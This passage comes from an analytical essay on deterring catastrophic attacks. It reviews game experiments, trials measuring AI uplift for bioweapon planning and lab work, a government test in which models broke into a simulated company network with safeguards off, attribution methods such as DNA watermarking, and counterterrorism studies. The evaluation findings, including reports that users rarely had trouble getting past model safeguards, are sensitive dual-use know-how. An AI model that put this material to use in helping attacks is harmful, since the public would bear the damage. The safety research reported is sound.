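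Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games of this kind with games that ended after a known number of rounds. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced betrayal, much as theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* also examined games in which the future mattered too little for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Cooperation fell to a low level as players gained experience, much as it does when people play only once.

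The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which combines data from many such experiments, confirms that people cooperate more often when cooperation can be an equilibrium. But cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is still a good choice for a player who is very unsure what the other will do.

The earlier security game shows how much these doubts can matter. Restraint was possible there at a discount factor of 0.5, but a player who saw an even chance that the other would attack in every round needed 0.6. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 3, these thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.4. If mutual restraint were still worth 3 but refraining while the other side attacks were worth −10 instead of 0, the doubtful player's threshold would rise to 0.87. The basic threshold would stay at 0.5, because it applies when neither player expects to be the victim. A government facing a group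 with a catastrophic weapon is closer to this last case, so the experiments give it less reason for confidence than the basic theory does.

The comparison between laboratory games and real attacks has other weaknesses. Players change their behaviour as they learn over many matches, but someone with a catastrophic weapon may use it only once, without practice. Players also usually know exactly what their partner did in the last round, whereas a government may not know who started an epidemic.

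### Destroying money in secret

A different game tests what people do when their victims can't identify them. In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), the economists Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced the "joy-of-destruction" game. Two players each receive some money and decide, at the same time, how much of the other's money to destroy, which earns them nothing. When players had no reason to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

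Abbink and Sadrieh's 2008 working paper describes a game in which players can destroy each other's money. The same people play repeatedly, so a victim who knows what happened can retaliate in a later round. In the hidden version, some money also disappeared at random, so victims couldn't be sure another player was responsible. In the open version, destruction soon died out. Improbable Research (2016), a website about unusual science, quotes Abbink and Sadrieh's explanation that fear of retaliation caused this decline.

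The two versions differ mainly in q, the chance in the deterrence formula that someone identifies and punishes the attacker. Everybody could do the damage without skill or preparation. The comparison therefore supports the claim that anonymity weakens restraint, at least among ordinary people and for minor harm. It also shows that some people will hurt a stranger for no material gain.

The result is partly reassuring, because players in the hidden version left their partner's money alone in about 60% of decisions even though they could have destroyed it easily and safely. Something other than inability or fear must have restrained them, perhaps a moral norm or simply a lack of interest. However, the figure counts decisions, not how many people are willing to do harm. A 40% rate of destruction could mean that two in five players destroy money at every opportunity, or that all of them do it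 occasionally. This difference would matter a great deal for catastrophic attacks, because even people who attack only occasionally add to the number of potential attackers.

Games with small sums of money, usually played by students, can't show how often people would commit mass murder. Players know that nobody will be badly hurt. The game also gives them little to do except destroy money, so some may do it out of boredom or because they think the experimenters expect it. These are reasons to think 40% greatly overstates people's willingness to do serious harm.

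The people who would attempt a catastrophic attack matter most here, but they are too rare for a laboratory study. If 1 person in 100,000 would attempt one, an experiment would need about 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including even one such person. That person might also respond to anonymity quite differently from everyone else, because someone who expects to die, or wants to be famous for the attack, may not care about hiding at all.

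### The first trials of AI assistance

Trials of AI assistance vary people's ability, and no participant faces a threat of punishment. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the web alone or the web and AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI might already be more skilled.

In 2024, RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI assistance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, reports that RAND used 15 teams and found no significant uplift. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial the same year involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88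 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic also found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were much weaker than today's, and participants wrote plans or answered questions instead of working in a laboratory. The trials were also large enough to detect only a large effect, so a finding of "no significant uplift" did not rule out a smaller one.

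By 2025, the findings were changing. The same comparison of trials lists an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, meaning that people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. This didn't directly contradict RAND's earlier result, because they relied on examples of what models could do, and a model can give sound guidance while adding little to what a person could find online.

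### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran the trial behind the earlier finding that AI made novices about four times more accurate. In the trial, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of problems for up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little over threefold. The reported figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracy rates.

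The trial was only partly randomised. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it, while the other 47 worked either only with AI or only without it. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. But the effect was large and appeared in seven of the eight sets of problems, so these flaws probably don't explain all of it.

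AI made no clear difference in the remaining set, where the researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the paper themselves, though technical problems with that set make the explanation uncertain. If this is right, AI helps novices partly by letting them find the right source faster.

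On three of the four sets with results from experts, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that many participants didn't know when to trust the model. Safeguards seem to have done little to stop participants, since about 90% gave no indication of difficulty getting past them.

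The trial also provides some evidence that people misjudge their odds, since both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%. If a plan depended on five such answers, and mistakes in them were independent, someone certain of all five would have less than a 2% chance of getting them all right.

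Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may hinder a dangerous user more than an open refusal, which can prompt the user to look elsewhere. Such answers could cause an attack to fail, but they would not deter someone who believed them. They could also harm honest researchers who ask similar questions.

### Biology in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical skills of 153 novices, rather than their knowledge, in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a subject related to biology, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without the filters that normally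 detect dangerous requests, and the others could use only the internet.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose the main outcome in advance: how many participants completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
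| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference means very little because there were only nine successes in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The clearest sign of a benefit was in the cell-growing task. People with AI completed it about six days sooner, and the difference in success was statistically significant among regular attenders. AI users also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although this didn't lead more of them to finish the core tasks.

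Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned one. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for those models and users.

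The trial had little chance of detecting a smaller effect on its main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

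A real attack would be harder than the trial in several ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock, and they did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. But they could work only in scheduled sessions and had no human teacher, whereas an attacker might have a year to work, an experienced accomplice, or much more practice at using AI.

### Later models

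The weak result was partly due to the models' mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what participants had done from their notebooks and conversations with AI. In one core task, only 29 people in the AI group had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people requested the right materials, which implied a success rate of 21% and made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

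The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have brought the others up to their level, though it would probably have helped some of the others. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, puts the cost of repeating a trial of this size at $1.9 million, or more than $12,000 per participant. Most developers rely on smaller studies, and new models appear faster than large trials can test them.

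The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of these small studies, published in November. Reflection compared novices planning a biological weapon with help from its new model, Beam, to novices using an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3, rather than comparing AI with the web. Novices using Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison measures how much danger a new release adds. The result doesn't show that Beam is safe, because a model can add almost no danger if other companies' models are already dangerous.

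### A simulated company network

Computer attacks don't require anyone to handle cells or chemicals, so AI can do more of the work itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the British government's AI Security Institute published on 1 December, describes a test that required OpenAI models to break into a realistic simulated company network without human help. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no deliberate weak point.

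*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulation, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

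The test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model for such attacks. Safeguards offer less protection as models with published weights catch up, because users can remove them from those models. The AI Security Institute found earlier in 2026 that these models were closer to the leading ones than in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that they might take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

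Breaking into one company falls far short of a catastrophic attack. To kill thousands of people this way, an attacker would have to find a system whose failure could kill that many, then defeat any backups and emergency procedures that protect it. The test also provides no evidence about attribution, because nobody was trying to trace the intruder.

### From greater ability to more attempts

These studies all measured success at a task and sometimes the time or money it took. In the deterrence formula, these measurements relate to p, the chance that an attack succeeds, and c, what it takes to prepare one. No trial measured how much participants would value a successful attack (B), fear punishment (L) or wish to kill anyone. The participants had volunteered for safety research, and those in the laboratory trial were paid hourly.

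The lone attacker in the earlier invented example had a 5% chance of success and would attack if it exceeded 6%. If AI multiplied his chance by 1.42, the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task, it would rise to 7.1% and he would attack. At the low end of the credible interval, it would fall to 3.7% and he would not. This is only an illustration, because a real attack involves many tasks, but even a modest uplift could change the decision of someone already close to attacking.

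The effect on the number of attempts therefore depends on how many people are close to their threshold. Suppose 1,000 people would attack if their odds were good enough, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Raising everyone's chance of success from 5% to 7% would lead to about 20 more attempts. If 900 of the thresholds were instead between 5% and 7%, the same increase would lead to 900 more attempts. The trials can't show whether the real population resembles either of these, or one in which nobody wants to attack.

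Ability is likely to grow faster than attempts. Most people who gain the ability will probably not want to use it, and some who do will give up. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 volunteers dropped out or missed too many sessions within eight weeks, even though they were paid. An attacker would have no wages and no supervisor, though a strong grievance might make up for that. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

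But the number of attempts could grow faster than attackers' ability. In the computer-based trial, AI made participants more confident as well as more accurate, and the extra confidence could encourage some hopeless attempts. Easier preparation would also let an attacker try again after an undetected failure. Someone with an independent 5% chance of success on each try would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

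## Statistical studies of who is identified and who is deterred

Laboratory games suggest that people do more harm when their victims can't identify them. Records of real attacks can show how often attackers go unidentified, and whether attacks become rarer after governments strengthen defences or threaten harsher punishment. These records are mostly of bombings, shootings and hijackings, and none includes an AI-enabled catastrophe.

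### How often investigators identify the attackers

The best-known figures come from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who asked whether a government could secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon and escape retaliation. Because nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, they studied conventional attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue of attacks worldwide. Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* reports that they examined more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008.

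Leah (2013) notes in *Article Review 25* that the database lists a culprit for only 40 to 45% of attacks overall, but Lieber and Press (2013) report in *The Sham of All Fears* that the rate rises steeply with the number of deaths. In the table below, the figure for the smallest attacks comes from a commentary on their work, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). The last column applies the threshold from the repeated game, 1/(1 + a), where a is the chance of attribution.

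| Attacks | Share attributed | Discount factor needed to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths, anywhere | 40% | 0.71 |
| More than 100 deaths, anywhere | 73% | 0.58 |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) | 0.51 |

If identification reliably led to punishment, the lowest of these rates could be enough to restrain many groups. The political group in the earlier hypothetical example would hold back if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 20%. But even the highest rate wouldn't deter attackers who expect to die, such as the September 11 hijackers.

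In the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press attribute the pattern to countries devoting more resources to finding the culprits after a worse attack. Investigators usually succeed through phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Laboratory analysis of the weapon plays only a small part.

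Effort may be only part of the explanation, because killing a hundred people has usually required an established organisation, and the authorities already know something about most of those. Many groups also claim their attacks for publicity. The identification rate is therefore probably lower for attackers who act alone and try to stay hidden. Identification doesn't always depend on a claim, though, and Press points out that the United States had firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaida well before the group took credit.

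The figure of 97% also rests on only 37 attacks. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to almost 100%. Even the lower end would be high, but future biological or computer attacks aren't a random draw from the same population.

### From the group to its sponsor

Lieber and Press use these rates to argue that governments won't give nuclear weapons to terrorists. A leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly, so using terrorists makes sense only if the leader expects to remain anonymous. The leader would also want a group that was skilled, had worked with the government for years and would keep the secret indefinitely. These requirements make the sponsor easier to trace, because few established groups have state sponsors, and those that do typically have only one. Among the countries that sponsored terrorism in 2013, Lieber and Press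 counted only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts this argument but considers the scenario unlikely. It thinks a group could more plausibly steal some of the world's roughly 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium and build a crude bomb. Leah adds that an individual, such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, might supply the material instead of a government. When a reader asked Press whether a government could blame a rogue part of its own security services, Press replied that an adviser who proposed relying on the enemy's mercy in this way would probably be hanged.

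The argument is strong for deliberate transfers of nuclear weapons because only states can produce the material, which keeps the list of suspects very short. But anyone can use a chatbot, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model, so learning that an attacker had used AI would narrow the list very little.

### Does this carry over to AI-enabled attacks?

An explosion has an obvious time and place, and investigators usually know quickly that somebody caused it. After an outbreak, they may first have to establish that there was an attack. INSS's *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2* lists the delay before symptoms appear as one obstacle to attributing a biological attack. During that delay, the attacker can leave the area, memories fade and security cameras record over old footage.

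Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include attribution in their strategy of deterrence by resilience. They want the United States to be able to determine quickly whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. They recommend turning FELIX, an American intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. The service would have a library of the design habits of laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and would share information with police and intelligence agencies. These are recommendations for August 2026 and later, so an attacker today would not face such a system.

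The anthrax letters of 2001 show how difficult it can be to identify an attacker. They killed five people in the United States, and the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, an army scientist who died before facing trial. The National Research Council later reviewed the biological, physical and chemical evidence, including the analysis of a flask of spores from an army laboratory. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The council had no mandate to assess the rest of the FBI's investigation, which may have been more persuasive. The letters also fall below the ten-death cut-off for the attacks with a 97% attribution rate.

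#### Tracing engineered DNA

Genetic engineers can often achieve the same result in several ways. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* explains that their choices depend on training, habits and available resources, and together can form a recognisable signature. Software can learn to match these signatures to laboratories. Its accuracy was 48% in 2018. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 70% when choosing among more than 1,300 laboratories.

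A public competition later in 2020 achieved still better results. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that 299 teams tried to match plasmids, small loops of DNA used in genetic engineering, to the laboratories that made them, using a dataset of 81,833 plasmids. The best team's first guess was right 81.9% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right laboratory 94.9% of the time.

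A first guess that is wrong almost one time in five is a useful lead but a poor basis for retaliation. Ruling out the innocent may be a more realistic use. When Crook and colleagues combined the four winning entries, a list of 177 of the 1,314 candidates was enough to include the right one 99% of the time. Investigators could then look for other evidence about those candidates. But the software's confidence estimates were often unreliable, so investigators would struggle to know how much weight to give them.

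Crook and colleagues warn of a "gulf" between the competition and real investigations. The plasmids came from a well-organised collection with known authors, whereas a cult or a lone attacker would probably have no previous work in any collection. The competition grouped laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids under a single label, "Unknown Engineered", so a match to that label would not identify anybody. An unmodified natural pathogen has no designer's signature to find. If AI made most of the design choices, investigators might learn more from the signature about the software than about its user.

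Developers could make the software's contribution easier to recognise. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, added a hidden statistical mark to the output of two AI models that write DNA. At each step, a secret key assigns ones and zeros to every possible next piece of DNA, and the software is slightly more likely to choose pieces with more ones. Someone with the key can later check whether a sequence contains more ones than chance would produce, without knowing where the AI-written part begins.

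The method found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary sequences was very probably below 1%. It still found all or nearly all of them when up to 2% of positions were randomly edited. Provatas and colleagues didn't test it against someone trying to remove the mark. Even a perfect mark would show only which model generated the DNA sequence, so investigators would still need records from whoever ran the model to find the user. A chatbot used only for advice would leave no mark in the DNA.

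#### Company records and downloaded models

A company that runs an AI model can record a user's questions, account details, payments and internet address. These records could reveal a plot before it succeeds or help investigators after an attack. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic evidently noticed these requests, but it may not have known who made them. Hiding one's country doesn't prove a plot, because some people do it to get around regional restrictions. The records would be more useful if the company checked identities and kept conversations for longer.

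Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If an attacker does this, no company sees their questions, so none can warn the police or search its records later. They can also leave out a watermark that the developer's own service would have added. But they still have to buy materials, find somewhere to work and travel to the target, and police can investigate all of these steps.

As an invented example, suppose investigators have a 60% chance of finding an attacker through accomplices or intercepted messages, a 40% chance through purchases and a 30% chance through an AI company's records. If these chances are independent, at least one method succeeds 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 83% of the time. For an attacker who works alone with a downloaded model, only the 40% chance through purchases remains. In this example, working alone lowers the chance of being found more than using a downloaded model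 does.

Lieber and Press want American officials to stop understating their ability to identify attackers, because understating it encourages enemies to think they could stay anonymous. This advice is sensible for nuclear weapons and large bombings, where the record supports it. For an engineered disease, a confident claim would be harder to justify, and an attacker who knew the field might not believe it.

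### Hijackers and metal detectors

Attribution can only deter attackers who respond to the risk of being caught. Hijackings provide some of the best evidence on this, because they were frequent and governments introduced countermeasures on known dates. The economist William Landes studied mainly American hijackings between 1961 and 1976. He estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, in addition to the 11 that occurred, if screening had not been compulsory and the risk of capture had stayed at its 1972 level.

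In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) examined whether terrorists responded in the same way as other hijackers. They collected records of 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed the 826 from 1947 to 1985 that were detailed enough. They counted hijackers as terrorists if they used or threatened violence for political, economic, religious or social goals. Other hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, or had personal reasons.

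Their model estimates how the rate of new attempts changed after each countermeasure, accounting for recent hijackings, the year and other circumstances. The most effective measures came in January and February 1973, when American airports installed metal detectors and placed police at passenger checkpoints, and Cuba agreed with the United States to return hijackers or put them on trial. The percentages and approximate confidence intervals below are calculated from their published coefficients.

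| Hijackings | Change in the rate after early 1973 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −61% | −72% to −46% |
| From American airports | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| By non-terrorists | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| By terrorists | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues' data don't justify their conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. Their best estimate is that the rate fell by almost half. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, and there were just 123 terrorist cases, compared with 700 others. The difference in how the two groups responded was well within what chance could produce, and Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that it offers only weak support for the claim that terrorists respond less. The evidence is consistent with terrorists responding as much as other hijackers, somewhat less, or not at all.

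Punishment appeared to matter too. After Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the rate of attempts to hijack planes to Cuba fell by about a third, and the estimated chance that such a hijacking would succeed fell from 86% to about 50%. The law may therefore have worked partly by removing a safe destination, and that effect is hard to separate from the threat of prison.

Tighter passenger screening in January 1972 didn't reduce American hijackings. Dugan and colleagues suggest that potential hijackers may not have known about the screening because it was less visible than metal detectors. But governments introduced six measures in less than two and a half years, so the earlier ones may have contributed to the effect of the 1973 measures.

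Successful hijackings also seemed to encourage more attempts. Dugan and colleagues found that the hijacking rate rose after several successes close together. They also cite Robert Holden's earlier estimate that, in the United States between 1968 and 1972, each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two more attempts. Failed hijackings had no such effect. If the same were true of AI-enabled attacks, the first success could weaken other people's restraint by raising their estimate of the odds of success, even if the authorities caught everyone involved.

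### What attackers do instead

A fall in hijackings is less encouraging if the hijackers switch to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such switching in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model allows the number of attacks of each type to depend on recent numbers of every other type. They tested whether the usual levels changed after each of six policies, which can show whether one kind of attack rose as another fell.

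They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other kinds of hostage-taking, and assassinations. Fortifying American embassies reduced attempts to seize them but led to more assassinations in the long run. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares this substitution to the way ordinary firms economise on scarce resources.

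Enders and Sandler's evidence for substitution makes it harder to believe that terrorist hijackers ignored metal detectors, because they would then have had no reason to change methods. Dugan and colleagues' estimate of a fall of almost half is uncertain, but it fits this evidence better than a finding of no effect would.

A fall in incidents can give a misleading impression of success. In an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler explains that attackers' shift from buildings to people may have reduced the number of recorded incidents while increasing casualties. A successful assassination always kills someone, whereas hijackings often ended without deaths. Similarly, a fall in dangerous requests to one chatbot would be weak evidence that AI safeguards were working if the users had moved to a downloaded model, where nobody could count their requests.

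This research has limits. The rise in kidnappings after 1973 may have had other causes, such as new conflicts or a fashion among militant groups. The data cover only attacks with an international element, such as foreign victims, so they miss most domestic terrorism. The attackers in the data also switched between methods that required similar people and equipment. Someone who had spent a year learning to grow a virus might find it harder to switch, or might have no interest in a method that killed fewer people.

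Enders and Sandler also examined President Ronald Reagan's tougher policy on terrorism, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. They found no noticeable long-term reduction in attacks on American interests. The raid was a direct test of punishing a state sponsor, but it was limited. A government that had suffered a catastrophe would probably retaliate far more heavily.

### When punishment makes things worse

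Punishment can also cause backlash, an increase in violence or in support for it. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) compared six British measures between 1969 and 1992, including a curfew in Belfast, imprisonment without trial, the treatment of paramilitary prisoners as ordinary criminals, and operations in which soldiers killed suspected attackers. It used the same kind of model as the hijacking study to estimate whether the risk of new attacks rose or fell after each measure.

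Overall, the results supported backlash more than deterrence. The only measure followed by a significant fall in attacks was Operation Motorman in July 1972, when thousands of soldiers retook neighbourhoods that armed groups had closed to the security forces. Motorman made it harder for those groups to store weapons and prepare attacks, so it may have worked as much through denial as through fear of punishment.

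The timing makes both results uncertain. Motorman followed some of the worst violence of the conflict, and attacks might have declined anyway. Imprisonment without trial began while the conflict was already escalating, so some of the later violence might have happened without it. Still, the study seriously challenges the assumption that harsher treatment must reduce attacks. A harsh measure can raise the expected loss for one attacker while persuading others to join.

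#### House demolitions

Suicide attackers die before they can be punished, but some care about the people they leave behind. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, the Israeli army demolished the family homes of suicide attackers and of others involved in attacks. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) uses data from 2000 to 2005 to compare the location and timing of these demolitions with the home districts of later suicide attackers.

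They separated punitive demolitions from precautionary ones, in which the army destroyed houses because of their location, not who lived there. When punitive demolitions rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between districts and months, the number of suicide attackers from an average district fell by about 12%. When precautionary demolitions rose by one standard deviation, the number rose by about 49%.

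These results suggest that a threat can still deter some people who are willing to die, and that punishing people regardless of what anyone in the household did can have the opposite effect. But the reduction was small and faded with time and distance. The army also didn't choose districts at random, and it was making arrests, imposing curfews and closing roads at the same time. Benmelech and colleagues could account for some of this, but perhaps not all.

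The finding does not justify the practice. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits collective penalties and punishing people for offences they did not personally commit, and demolishing a family's home punishes parents and children who may have had no part in the attack. Israel's Supreme Court has generally allowed demolitions on the grounds that they are meant to deter, not punish. Human rights organisations and many legal scholars reject that distinction because the family loses its home either way. Many people would also think it wrong to make innocent people suffer to influence someone else, even if it reliably saved lives.

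Even without these objections, the method would be of little use against AI-enabled catastrophes. It would work only if a government knew who the attacker was and the attacker cared about relatives whom a contagious disease might kill anyway.

### How little rigorous evidence there is

Governments have tried many measures against terrorism, but researchers have carefully evaluated very few of them. CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Justice Department, gives examples ranging from no-fly lists and fortified embassies to foreign aid, hostage negotiation and gas masks. In 2006, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley published a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that assesses evidence on social policy. They found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism but only seven evaluations that were even moderately rigorous.

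Public Safety Canada, a government department, summarises the results as an almost complete absence of high-quality evidence. Metal detectors appeared to reduce hijackings, though attackers may have switched to other methods, such as assassination. Some other measures showed no sign of reducing terrorism and may have increased it. Without good evidence for a measure, a government can't cite past success as proof that its threats will restrain the next attacker, though the measure may still work. Lum (2008) argued that governments should evaluate existing policies as well as new ones.

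The research has grown since then, including the studies of Northern Ireland and house demolitions. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* distinguishes measures that make attacks harder or riskier, destroy a group's resources, or make peaceful action easier. The studies above mostly concern defence and punishment, so they provide much less evidence on whether better peaceful alternatives would restrain people.

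### Attacks that leave no record

Terrorism databases record attacks and sometimes failed attempts, but they can't record attacks that someone considered and abandoned. Researchers have to estimate the number of deterred attacks by comparing what happened with what they think would otherwise have happened. This is possible for hijackings because there were dozens of attempts a year before metal detectors were introduced, with 39 from American airports alone in 1969.

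Catastrophic attacks are too rare to study with the same method. Suppose a new threat of punishment halves their rate, from one every 20 years to one every 40. The chance of no attack in the next 20 years would be 61%, compared with 37% if the threat had no effect. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the threat worked, and a single attack would not show that it had failed.

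Governments also tend to introduce new measures when violence is at its worst. Suppose that attacks vary randomly around an average of ten a month, and that a government acts after a month with fifteen. On average, there will be ten attacks the next month even if the measure does nothing, and the fall of a third will look like success. If violence is building towards a war, a useful measure can look like a failure because attacks keep rising. Dugan and colleagues allowed for the general trend over time, but no statistical adjustment can fully reveal what would have happened without the policy.

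None of these studies measured what attackers believed, which the deterrence formula depends on. If no hijacking took place, the data would look the same whether a potential hijacker had never heard of metal detectors, feared prison, or couldn't get a gun through the airport. In the last case, the hijacker was prevented from attacking without being deterred. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish prevention from deterrence.

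The people in the data also differ from the attackers who matter most here. Most belonged to organisations that expected to continue, or wanted something that required them to survive, such as a ransom or a new life in Cuba. The American aviation agency whose records Dugan and colleagues used counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination and weren't immediately killed or arrested, so by its definition the September 11 hijackings were failures.

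## Case histories of groups that held back and groups that tried

Attack databases rarely show what a group wanted or what it expected to happen next. The history of a single group sometimes does, because its leaders gave interviews, negotiated with governments or left documents behind. But a group that does not attack after a government threatens it may never have wanted to, so Trager and Zagorcheva looked for a group that had already done what governments wanted to prevent and then came under a new threat.

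### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva chose as a case study the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. Its founder, Hashim Salamat, had split from an older movement in 1977 with several thousand fighters. The older movement made peace with the government in 1996, but within a month the MILF and the army were fighting. In 2000 the army overran the MILF's main base, Camp Abubakar, and the group fought on. Trager and Zagorcheva take this as a sign that its members were highly motivated, so threats to their lives were unlikely to be enough to deter them.

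The MILF had also helped foreign jihadists. According to Western and Asian intelligence sources, it opened Camp Abubakar to them at Osama bin Laden's request. An instructor from Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian group with links to al-Qaida, taught bomb-making at an MILF camp.

After the September 11 attacks, the American and Philippine governments threatened to add the MILF to the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. Meanwhile, the Philippine government continued peace talks and seemed willing to grant much of what the group wanted.

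In November 2002, the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It told Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that lived largely off kidnapping, to stay out of its territory. Later it gave the army information for strikes in one of its own strongholds, some of it about former MILF members.

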